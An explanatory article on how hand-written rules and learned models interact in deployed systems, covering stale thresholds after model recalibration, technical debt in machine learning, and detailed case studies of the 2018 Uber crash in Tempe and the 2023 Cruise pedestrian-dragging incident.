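# Hidden interactions between hand-written rules and learned models in deployed systems

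## How rules and learned models are combined, and why testing each alone is not enough

Hidden interactions between hand-written rules and learned models are effects that appear only when the two run together in one product. A learned model gets its behaviour from being fitted to data, as a spam classifier or a large language model does. A hand-written rule is behaviour that a person specified directly, such as a line of code, a cut-off, a list of banned words, a weight in a formula or an instruction in English. Most deployed AI products contain both. An email service might use a model to estimate how likely each message is to be spam, and a rule to move everything above a certain score into the junk folder. The junk folder can work badly even if engineers have tested the model and the rule separately and found the model accurate and the rule correct.

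Most of the code in a system that uses machine learning is usually ordinary code. In *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems*, Sens, Knopp and colleagues (2024) analysed 2,928 open-source systems and found that on average about a third of the functions had anything to do with machine learning. *The Product Beyond the Model* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covered only software with a user interface, where the average product had 23,000 lines of machine-learning code and 971,000 lines of other code. Much of the ordinary code has nothing to do with any prediction. Interactions arise in the smaller portion that shapes a model's inputs or decides what happens to its outputs.

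### Where a rule can sit

A rule can run upstream of the model, meaning before it. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to engineering practice at Google, Zinkevich advises engineers whose spam filter already has a blocklist of senders to block those messages outright instead of making the model relearn the list. The model, now downstream of the blocklist, receives only the mail that the list lets through.

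The simplest rule applied after the model is a threshold, a hand-set cut-off on the model's score that triggers an action. *Machine Learning in the Wild* (Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phishing detector that blocks an email only if the model's estimated probability that it is malicious is above 80%. Other downstream rules are overrides, which replace, delay or block an action that the model's output would have caused. A medical program may refuse to prescribe two incompatible drugs together, whatever the model recommends. In the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a rule delayed emergency braking by one second. "Guardrail" is a loose term for any filter on a model's inputs or outputs, since the filter may be a word list or a second learned model.

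A fallback is a fixed behaviour placed around the model that takes over when a check finds normal operation unsafe or uncertain. Seek, a phone app that identifies plants and animals, runs one model on the phone and switches to an online model when the local model's confidence is low.

With language models, a rule can also be written into the instructions. The developer of a shop's chatbot can write a system prompt, which is text placed before whatever the customer types. It may contain a line such as "do not promise refunds", an example from *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026). Unless someone also enforces the rule with a check in code, its effect depends only on how the model responds to it, and the next version of the model may respond differently.

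Finally, a rule can affect a model through its training data. Suppose a filter blocks 75% of spam and its owners train the next model on the messages that users report. Users can report only the messages that reach them, so the blocked spam never enters the data. Researchers call this selective labels. Zinkevich recommends exempting 1% of all traffic from the filter and training on that traffic, which reduces the share of spam blocked from 75% to a little over 74%. The same guide describes a data pipeline built for What's Hot, a part of the Google Plus social network. The pipeline discarded older posts because What's Hot ranked fresh ones. Engineers then copied it for another part of the network, the Stream, where older posts still mattered, and the copy also discarded them.

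How often products contain such rules seems to depend on what they do with a prediction. Arshid and colleagues examined 45 open-source projects in high-risk fields whose software acts on a model's output, and 40 of them processed the output first. That count includes retries and votes among several models, so some of the 40 may have no hand-written rule in the strict sense. By contrast, Nahar and colleagues found that 21 of 30 products used raw predictions, but 23 of the 30 only display the prediction and leave a person to decide. Products that automate decisions appear more likely to check predictions first, though only five of the 30 fully automated anything, which is too few for a firm comparison.

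### What counts as an interaction

Two changes interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a team rates the quality of its current product at 80 out of 100. One engineer improves a rule while another improves the model.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 80 | 82 |
| New rule | 81 | 76 |

Beside the old model, the new rule adds 1 point. Beside the new model, it takes away 6. The interaction is the difference between those two effects:

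(76 − 82) − (81 − 80) = −6 − 1 = −7

Comparing the new model's effect under the new and old rules gives the same number: (76 − 81) − (82 − 80) = −7. If the effects added up, the product with both changes would score 80 + 1 + 2 = 83, but it scores 7 less. Interactions can also be positive, and small ones sometimes disappear when a team measures quality on a different scale. This one would remain on any scale that keeps better scores above worse ones, because the new rule raises the score with the old model and lowers it with the new one.

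A component test checks one part while the others are absent, fixed or simulated. In this example, one engineer tests the new rule with the existing model and records a score of 81, and a colleague tests the new model with the existing rule and records 82. Both scores are improvements and the team releases both changes, but nobody has tested the new rule with the new model. Only a system test, which runs the whole product in the configuration users get, measures the effect of both changes together.

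Some standard testing advice leaves this gap open. Zinkevich tells engineers to test the infrastructure separately from the learning, using a fixed model. This is a good way to find a broken pipeline, but it cannot show how the pipeline will behave with a future model. Google's *Production ML systems* recommends running integration tests, which check that components work together, for each new version of the model or the software. These tests come closer to filling the gap if they run the new model and the new software together and measure the quality of the result. A test that only confirms that data flows from end to end would pass whether the quality was 76 or 83.

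Looking for the cause afterwards is confusing too. One common method is ablation, which means removing one part of a system to measure what it contributed. Removing the new rule from the finished product raises quality from 76 to 82, which suggests that the rule is at fault. Restoring the rule and removing the new model raises quality to 81, which suggests that the model is at fault. Yet each improved quality when it was the only change. *Towards ML-Integration and Training Patterns for AI-Enabled Systems* (Peldszus, Knopp and colleagues, 2025) describes any model or piece of ordinary code in such a system as potentially the weakest link in the chain. That description does not fit the results in this table, because neither the rule nor the model is weak on its own.

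A team also can't test every combination, since ten changes that can each be included or left out make 1,024 configurations. Many projects lack even tests of the individual components. Only 33% of the systems that Sens and colleagues analysed contained any unit tests (tests of small pieces of code). Of the 30 products that Nahar and colleagues studied, 23 had tests for their ordinary software but only 8 had tests for their models. These are open-source projects, many of them small, and large companies probably do better.

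### A threshold that outlives its model

Suppose a messaging service blocks any message that its model scores at 0.9 or more for harmfulness, and 80 out of 100 harmful messages reach that score. The team then trains a new model that more often ranks a harmful message above a harmless one. It is also better calibrated, meaning that its scores more closely match how often messages with those scores are harmful. The old model was overconfident and gave 0.95 to many messages that deserved 0.7. The new model scores these messages lower, so the service now blocks only 30 of the 100 harmful messages.

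The model's own test shows an improvement. Such tests often measure the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If an engineer halved every score, AUC would not change, but no message could reach 0.9. Zinkevich notes that many teams check AUC before they release a model; that check would catch a broken model but pass this one. The rule's test also passes, because the code still blocks a score of 0.93 and admits a score of 0.85. Yet the service now catches 30% of harmful messages, down from 80%.

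Arguably, the service has only now begun to apply its rule as written, since a cut-off of 0.9 on a calibrated score blocks messages that are at least 90% likely to be harmful. With the old model, the same cut-off also blocked many messages that were much less likely to be harmful. Nobody had chosen that policy, but it was the one the service applied. The effect of the 0.9 cut-off therefore depended on the old model's errors. Once someone notices the problem, it is easy to fix by choosing a new cut-off using labelled messages that were not used in training. If the new model ranks messages better near that cut-off, the service can again catch 80% of harmful messages, with fewer false alarms than before.

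In real products, the rule and the model may belong to different companies. OpenAI offers developers a moderation model that scores several kinds of harm from 0 to 1, and developers can build their own policies on those scores. The company says in its guide that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and that such policies "may need recalibration over time". The performance figures in OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* are areas under the precision–recall curve, another measure that depends only on ranking, so a developer who watched only that figure could see it rise while a filter built on the scores stopped working.

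### "Changing anything changes everything"

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) wrote the best-known account of such problems, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They start from technical debt, Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the extra work that shortcuts in software cause later. They argue that machine learning adds a kind of debt that lies in the relations between components, so cleaning up the code does not remove it.

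The central issue is entanglement, in which changing one part of a learned system changes how other parts behave. If the distribution of one input to a model shifts, or an engineer adds a new input, the weights on all the other inputs may change. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extend it to learning settings, sampling methods and data selection. They also apply it to ensembles, which are groups of models whose outputs the system combines. An ensemble often works well because its members make different mistakes, so making one member more accurate can make the ensemble less accurate if that member's remaining mistakes now coincide with those of the others.

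A correction cascade begins when a team has a model for one problem, needs a model for a slightly different one, and takes the shortcut of training a small second model to correct the first one's output. Later, someone adds a third model to correct the second. Because each model is fitted to the errors of the one before it, the team can end up unable to improve any single model without making the system worse. Hydari and colleagues see a similar problem in the system prompts of AI agents, where teams keep adding lines such as "be polite" or "respond in JSON" until nobody can edit the prompt safely.

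Undeclared consumers are systems that use a model's output without the model owners' knowledge, perhaps by reading it from a log file. If one of them contains a threshold, the failure in the messaging example can happen in a department that the owners have never dealt with. Pipeline jungles are data-preparation code that has grown piece by piece into a tangle of scrapes, joins and sampling steps. Engineers can often test this code only by running it from end to end.

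The paper's other main concern is the feedback loop, in which a system's decisions alter the data later used to train or evaluate it. In a direct loop, the model influences the selection of its own training data, as the spam filter did. In a hidden loop, two systems affect each other through the world. Sculley and colleagues imagine a web page on which one system chooses the products and another chooses the reviews. Improving either system changes what people click on, which changes the other's data. The two systems need not share code or even an owner. For example, the trading models of rival investment firms can affect each other through the market.

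The engineers devote only a short passage to hand-written rules. They observe that people often set decision thresholds by hand, and that an old threshold may be invalid once the model updates on new data. They suggest learning the threshold from held-out data instead.

The paper by Sculley and colleagues is an experience report. They ran no experiment, counted no incidents and compared no systems, and they concede that technical debt has no strict metric. Their report is good evidence that experienced engineers ran into these problems, but poor evidence of how common or serious the problems are. Taken literally, the slogan is also too strong, since many changes have effects too small to matter, although it is hard to know beforehand which ones. Nahar and colleagues have since provided a modest measurement from the change histories of their 30 products. In 12 of them, developers changed machine-learning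 code and other code together more often than chance would predict. In one, the script that trains a speech recogniser also updates a button on the screen. In the other 18, developers changed the two kinds of code together less often than chance would predict, but more often than one would expect if the parts were cleanly separated.

Newer papers have mostly applied the same vocabulary to language models. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) introduces the term "prompt debt" for problems such as stray phrases in a prompt whose purpose no one remembers, and prompts that work only with one model version. Hydari and colleagues also rely on argument and on an insurance workflow that one of them observed.

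### The missing specifications

Testing components separately works well for most software, and Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) explain why in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, using a tax program as an example. One component computes income, another computes deductions, and another writes out the return. Each has a specification, which determines whether an output is correct for a given input. If every component meets its specification, the return is correct. If the return is wrong, an engineer can find the faulty component by checking them one at a time. Correcting a component never makes the whole program less correct, although it may expose an existing bug.

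Learned models have no such specification, and usually could not have one. Engineers train a model to caption images because nobody can state what makes a caption right. They measure the model's average performance instead, such as 95% of answers correct on a test set. Averages do not combine as specifications do, because an average does not show which inputs the model gets wrong. A rule downstream may act only on a rare kind of input, and most of the errors could be on those inputs. Improving one part also does not guarantee a better system. In one captioning system, researchers corrected the output of the first of three models and got a worse caption.

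The hand-written rule, by contrast, has a specification, which can give engineers false confidence. They can completely verify the rule "block at 0.9 or more". But the messaging service wants to block harmful messages, and whether the rule does that depends on an assumption about what a score of 0.9 means. The assumption held for the old model, but nobody wrote it down.

Kästner and colleagues argue that this problem also arises without machine learning. Telephone engineers encountered it in the 1990s, when call forwarding and call waiting required different responses to a call to a busy line. It also occurs in blogging software. One WordPress plugin replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another turns the characters ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it replaces the end of the weather tag. Each plugin does what its author intended. Kästner and colleagues point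 out that most such combinations work, and that engineers have no choice but to divide large systems into parts. They conclude that teams should keep doing so, expect interactions, and test whether the combined system serves its purpose.

They argue from examples, mostly of models joined to other models. The argument extends easily to rules, because some of the remedies they recommend are rules. For example, when several components of a self-driving car propose different speeds, the designers can have the car always take the lowest. This rule settles conflicts nobody foresaw, but it rests on the unstated assumption that slower is safer, which is false for a car on a railway crossing.

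## A fatal crash in Tempe: object classification, erased tracking history and a one-second braking delay

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car going 39 mph struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with its own sensors and software. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

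The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, explains those seconds in its report HAR-19/03, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its companion *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software in more detail. Most of the data came from Uber, and staff from Uber and Volvo belonged to the group that examined the software. The investigators had Uber replay the sensor data for them and found that the car's recorded movements matched those on Volvo's own recorders.

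### How the software predicted movement

The software labeled each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other" (unknown). It then predicted where the object would go, using the object's tracking history (the places where the sensors had already detected it) and a goal that depended on the label. For example, it normally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane.

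Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. It predicted the object's path afresh from its current position, plus a goal if the new label came with one. Objects labelled "other" had no goals, and the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software could still predict from their measured speed that they would cross the road, but only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

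The driving system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. The NTSB's timeline, slightly condensed, shows what it did instead. All the labels after the first came from lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
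| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right the whole time, but until the last line none of the predictions had her entering the car's path. After almost every change of label, the software had only her current position and assumed she would stay there. When a label lasted, the software regained only a little tracking history, 0.3 seconds at the 3.9-second mark and 0.1 seconds at the 2.5-second mark. Both times the prediction followed the goal associated with the label, so the software expected her to travel along the left lane like a car or a cyclist.

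At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg on the right. This would have been sensible for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path and the car could no longer steer around her. The software registered an emergency only then, 4.4 seconds after first detecting her.

The unstable labels and the discarded tracking history did more harm together than either would have done alone. With the history, the software could have used a few successive positions to tell that something was crossing the road, whatever it was. A test of the labelling component alone could have counted the wrong labels, but it would not have shown that switching between two wrong labels can be worse than keeping one of them.

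It is less clear why the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. In one passage the NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, which would mean that her location affected her label. But in its analysis the NTSB treats labels and goals as separate problems, and says the software could identify pedestrians but would not predict jaywalking. The second account fits the rest of the description better, because Uber had a rule for predicting the paths of pedestrians who were not at a crosswalk. That rule would have been pointless if the software could never recognise pedestrians there.

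### The emergency rules

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 70% of gravitational acceleration, or a jerk above 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as a jolt. At 5 m/s³, a car that is not yet braking needs 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², but the software in Tempe registered the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

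In an emergency, the software began what Uber called action suppression. It held back any planned braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because of false alarms, in which the software detected a hazard that did not exist and the car might brake or swerve violently.

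After that second, the software checked whether braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision. If so, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed. If not, the software would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually, without using maximum braking just to make the crash less severe.

As the NTSB describes them, these rules allowed hard braking mainly when the situation had improved during the one-second delay. If an obstacle stays in the car's path and avoiding it requires more than the permitted braking, then after a second's wait the car is closer and needs to brake even harder. The check after the delay will therefore usually fail as well, unless the obstacle has moved, the software has found a way round it or the original alarm was wrong.

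In Tempe the situation did not improve, and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

### How much difference the rules made

The estimates that follow are the writer's own, not the NTSB's. When action suppression began, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s), and the recorded speeds put it about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. If it had braked at 7 m/s² immediately, its speed at that point would have been:

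√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph

Under the jerk limit, however, the deceleration could only build up gradually. If it rose from zero at 5 m/s³, the car would lose 2.5*t*² m/s in *t* seconds. It would reach Herzberg after about 1.24 seconds, having lost only 3.8 m/s, and hit her at about 35 mph. But the car was already slowing at about 1 m/s² because it was due to turn right at the next junction. If the deceleration rose from that level instead, the car would hit her at about 31 mph.

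| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None beyond the slowing for the turn (what happened) | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | 31 to 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 20 m/s³ (Uber's limit after the crash) | 22 to 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² immediately | 17 mph |

The last figure is a lower bound for that deceleration, because real brakes take time to build up force. All the estimates assume that Herzberg would still have been in front of the car. With the hardest braking in the table, the car would have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, and she might have walked another half metre.

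The jerk limit therefore mattered as well as the delay. The rules' effects also overlapped. If Uber had removed only the delay, the software would still not have braked hard, because it could not avoid the collision within its limits, and the main gain would have been an alert one second earlier. If Uber had removed only the rule against braking to soften a crash, the car would have had 0.2 seconds to brake and would have slowed by at most about 2 mph more. An engineer testing these changes one at a time could have concluded that neither rule mattered.

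If the software had correctly predicted Herzberg's path earlier, none of the emergency rules would have mattered. At 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that she would cycle along the left lane, the car was about 48 metres away. Braking within both limits would have stopped it in about 42 metres.

### Why Uber accepted the delay

The concern about false alarms was reasonable. Uber used the term "bad experiences" for incidents such as hard braking or a violent jerk. In one week of March 2017, its cars averaged two miles between them on a loop in Tempe, according to internal figures that BuzzFeed obtained and CityLab (2018) repeated. Those figures are from a year before the crash, and the software changed in between. Sudden braking can also be dangerous in traffic. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another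 vehicle hit the test car from behind, but the list does not show how many of those followed unnecessary braking.

Business Insider reported a less flattering explanation in November 2018, based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. In November 2017, a product manager asked engineers to aim for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a demonstration planned for the end of the year. Two days later, several engineers said in an email that they were turning off the car's ability to make emergency manoeuvres. They argued that these manoeuvres were risky if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. A few weeks later they restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

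The timing suggests that Uber may have wanted a smoother ride as well as fewer false alarms, but the engineers' stated reason was safety. One former engineer told Business Insider that teams sometimes did not know when another team had disabled a feature. Others described Uber's simulation testing before the crash as almost non-existent. The sources were unnamed, several were plainly angry with their managers, and Uber disputed some of the details.

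The NTSB's judgement was fairly mild. It accepted that briefly suppressing braking might be reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected. But it criticised the suppression for removing layers of protection, particularly when combined with a design that did not brake solely to make a crash less severe.

### The Volvo brakes and the operator

The Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Uber avoided these possible interactions by disabling Volvo's system, but its own software did not do everything that system could.

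Volvo later simulated how its system would have performed, with 20 variations in Herzberg's speed and angle of crossing. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 variations the car missed her, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reconstructed the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

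The Volvo system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered an emergency, which suggests that late recognition was only part of the problem. Police tests showed that on that road surface the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², well above the limit Uber had set.

With the factory system off and its own emergency braking restricted, Uber relied on the operator. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that would have prevented the crash.

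The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Automation complacency is the tendency of people who supervise an automated system to stop paying attention, especially if it rarely fails. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

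That statement mentions neither the erased history nor action suppression by name. The NTSB's findings do address the software, concluding that Uber had not adequately managed its known limitations and that the restriction on emergency braking had increased the risk of testing on public roads. The statement of cause is also compatible with a technical explanation of the crash, because the rules depended on an attentive operator and the car did not have one. Uber had made an attentive operator less likely about five months earlier, when it cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings.

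Uber also knew that people jaywalk, though its software had no goal for jaywalking. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that operators trained for encounters with jaywalkers.

### What Uber changed

Uber returned to public roads in December 2018 with new rules. The software now kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber shortened the action suppression delay in stages while it checked for false alarms, then removed it. It allowed the car to brake hard even if this would only make a crash less severe, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. It also moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system's brake commands would take priority, so that the factory braking could stay on. Two employees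 again rode in each car.

Uber told the NTSB that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms. But by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The crash car had been going about 44 mph, so the result does not show how often the new software would brake unnecessarily at that speed.

Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that this version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before that time. The result is encouraging but does not isolate the effect of the new rules, because the September version included other changes and a correct, early label would have helped even under the old rules.

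### Which parts were learned

The NTSB describes what the software did but says much less about how Uber built it. The braking limits, the one-second delay, the decision not to brake merely to soften a crash and the discarding of tracking history were all design choices, so they count as hand-written rules. The object labels very probably came from learned models, which were the normal way to recognise objects in lidar and camera data by 2018, but this is an inference.

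It is less clear whether the car's predictions were learned or hand-written. In August 2018, five months after the crash, Djuric, Radosavljevic and colleagues at Uber's self-driving division published a neural network that predicted how vehicles would move. In *Uncertainty-aware Short-term Motion Prediction of Traffic Actors for Autonomous Driving*, they wrote that most self-driving systems then in use relied on engineered methods instead. Some projected an object's current motion forward, and others assumed that vehicles would follow their lanes. The goals in the NTSB's description resemble the second method. So the crash car may well have combined learned labels with largely hand-written predictions, but Djuric and colleagues do not say what software the car ran.

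If a learned model produced the labels, the first half of the failure was an interaction between that model's unstable labels and a rule that worked only with stable ones. If hand-written rules produced the labels, it was an interaction between rules, and the case is weaker evidence about learned models in particular. The emergency rules interacted with each other in either case.

### Was the design unusual?

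Few outsiders can inspect a self-driving car's code, but the Chinese company Baidu publishes the source code of its system, Apollo. *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found 28 learned models in version 5.0, which had about 621,000 lines of code. The models recognised traffic lights, lanes and obstacles and predicted how other road users would move.

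In Apollo, a large amount of ordinary code ran between the models and revised their outputs. Some of it removed impossible results, such as a traffic light whose outline had a negative area, and some applied thresholds. If no colour of a traffic light scored above 0.5, Apollo recorded the colour as unknown. It also discarded lidar detections with a confidence below 0.1 and clusters of fewer than three lidar points. Users could change most of these values in a configuration file, so two cars running the same models could behave differently.

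Other code used a model's earlier outputs to override its current one. If the model failed to recognise a traffic light's colour, a tracker could substitute the colour it had recently recorded. The tracker also applied constraints, such as that a yellow light does not turn green in the next moment. The Tempe car, by contrast, discarded an object's tracking history when its label changed. Relying on earlier outputs may make a tracker slow to register a real change, but it protects the rest of the system from a model whose output changes erratically.

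In Apollo, as in Uber's car, an object's label helped determine how the software predicted its movement. Pedestrians went to a model that used their past positions and the people around them, while vehicles went to other models depending on whether they were in a lane or near a junction. A pedestrian with the wrong label could therefore reach a model made for something else. Apollo also sorted obstacles into "caution", "normal" and "ignorable", and did not use a learned model to predict the movement of ignorable ones. Peng and colleagues show that Uber's software was not alone in depending on labels, but they do not report whether a change of label erased an obstacle's history in Apollo, so their work does not show that such erasure was common. They also did not look for anything like action suppression.

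The automated tests that ran with each new build of Apollo's public code executed only 21.5% of its lines and 13.3% of its branches, the alternative routes that code can take at each decision. The component that perceives the surroundings had 159 test files, and the one that predicts movement had 44. Apollo's developers confirmed to Peng and colleagues that they had put extra effort into perception because so much else depended on it. Baidu also tested its cars on the road, and may have had tests that it did not publish. But the percentages measure only whether code ran, not whether anyone checked how its result affected the next model. Peng and colleagues concluded that research on testing had focused on single models, and that the combined behaviour of models and code needed its own tests.

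### How driving software has changed since

Developers have since used learned models for more of the prediction. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues, September 2018), by largely the same team as before, described a network that predicts several possible paths for each road user and a probability for each. The team tested it in cars on closed courses. Such software can allow for both a cyclist staying in the lane and the same cyclist crossing it. *Predicting Motion of Vulnerable Road Users using High-Definition Maps and Efficient ConvNets* (2019) applied learned prediction to people outside cars, with training data that included 2.4 million examples of pedestrians and 520,000 of bicyclists. More recently, companies including Tesla and Wayve have trained networks that cover most of the process from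 camera images to a driving path.

A network that passes on richer information than a single label removes one weakness of the Tempe car. Engineers still have to decide how hard a car should brake when the network may be wrong, and what the car should do if nobody is in the driver's seat to take over. Cruise and Waymo, which ran cars without operators, had to write rules for the second case as well.

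## Fallback rules in driverless cars: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025

A car with nobody in the driver's seat needs a rule for what to do when something goes wrong. Usually it stops where it is, pulls over, or sends a request to a remote employee. The intended result is what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the definition only requires the risk to be reduced, not minimized. A car can stop in front of an ambulance, and a car that is pulling over is still moving. A fallback is safe only if the estimate that triggers it is correct and the surroundings are as its designers assumed.

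### The collision in San Francisco

The fullest account of the Cruise crash comes from reports by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024). Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, commissioned the reports and filed them with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for paid robotaxi rides.

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the street ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph without braking, carried her on its hood and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

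Cruise's software had tracked the woman correctly up to that point, but the tracking became intermittent within a second of the Nissan's impact. The software last labelled her a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. It still detected that something occupied the road, and it began to brake and steer to the right 0.25 seconds before the car hit her. This slowed the car only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

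After any collision, the software estimated what the car had hit, which side had taken the impact and how severe the collision was. If it judged the collision severe enough, it ordered an emergency stop and the car stayed where it was. For a less severe collision, it ordered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulled over out of traffic.

The software used tracking data from the moment before the impact to locate it. The car's body hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors that supplied the data, leaving only her raised leg in view, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, recorded a side impact and began to pull over.

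The left front wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It stayed still for about a twentieth of a second, then set off again with her underneath, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet.

The car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop. Exponent calls the misclassification of the collision as a side impact the root cause of the dragging and the map error a contributing factor. Correcting either error would probably have prevented the dragging. If the software had classified the impact as frontal, the car would have made an emergency stop. If the map had been correct, the car would presumably have met the pull-over rule's requirements where it was.

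A second fallback ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's motion and made a wheel slip. 5.8 seconds after the impact, the mismatch in wheel speeds put the car into what Cruise called a degraded state, and the car stopped three seconds later. Cruise ranked these states by how much driving ability the car had left. The car would pull over for a moderate fault and stop quickly in its own lane for the worst. This fallback worked even though the software never recognised why the wheel was slipping. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a safety engineer's reanalysis of the two reports.

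### What the rule depended on

Cruise had protected its post-collision rule against one of the problems in Tempe. The rule treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a person, so it still applied when the software repeatedly lost the label "pedestrian". Exponent therefore ruled out the unstable labels as a cause of the dragging. However, the rule also depended on the person's location, and it had no equally cautious assumption for when the sensors could barely determine it.

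The mistaken estimate of position may not have come from a learned model. Exponent identifies the software that predicted other road users' movements as a deep-learning model, but Cruise blacked out most of the passages on how the car detected objects and collisions. The legible part describes a "dynamic threshold" that used several streams of data. Engineers could have written this threshold by hand or fitted it to data. Learned models very probably did some of the detection and tracking, as they did in most self-driving cars by then. If so, learned perception interacted here with a hand-written choice of response.

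The prediction model is the only part known to be learned, and it played a role mainly in the seconds before the crash. As the woman crossed the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. She was, but Koopman objects that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan then became consistent with a collision between them, but the planning software checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's own path.

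Koopman also argues that the car had time to stop before hitting her. Exponent calculated that it would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when she landed in its lane, so stopping was physically possible only if the software had recognised her instantly. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but concluded that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

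### The recall

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect narrowly. After hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path, a car might pull over when it should stay still. The recall covered all 950 copies of the driverless software. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

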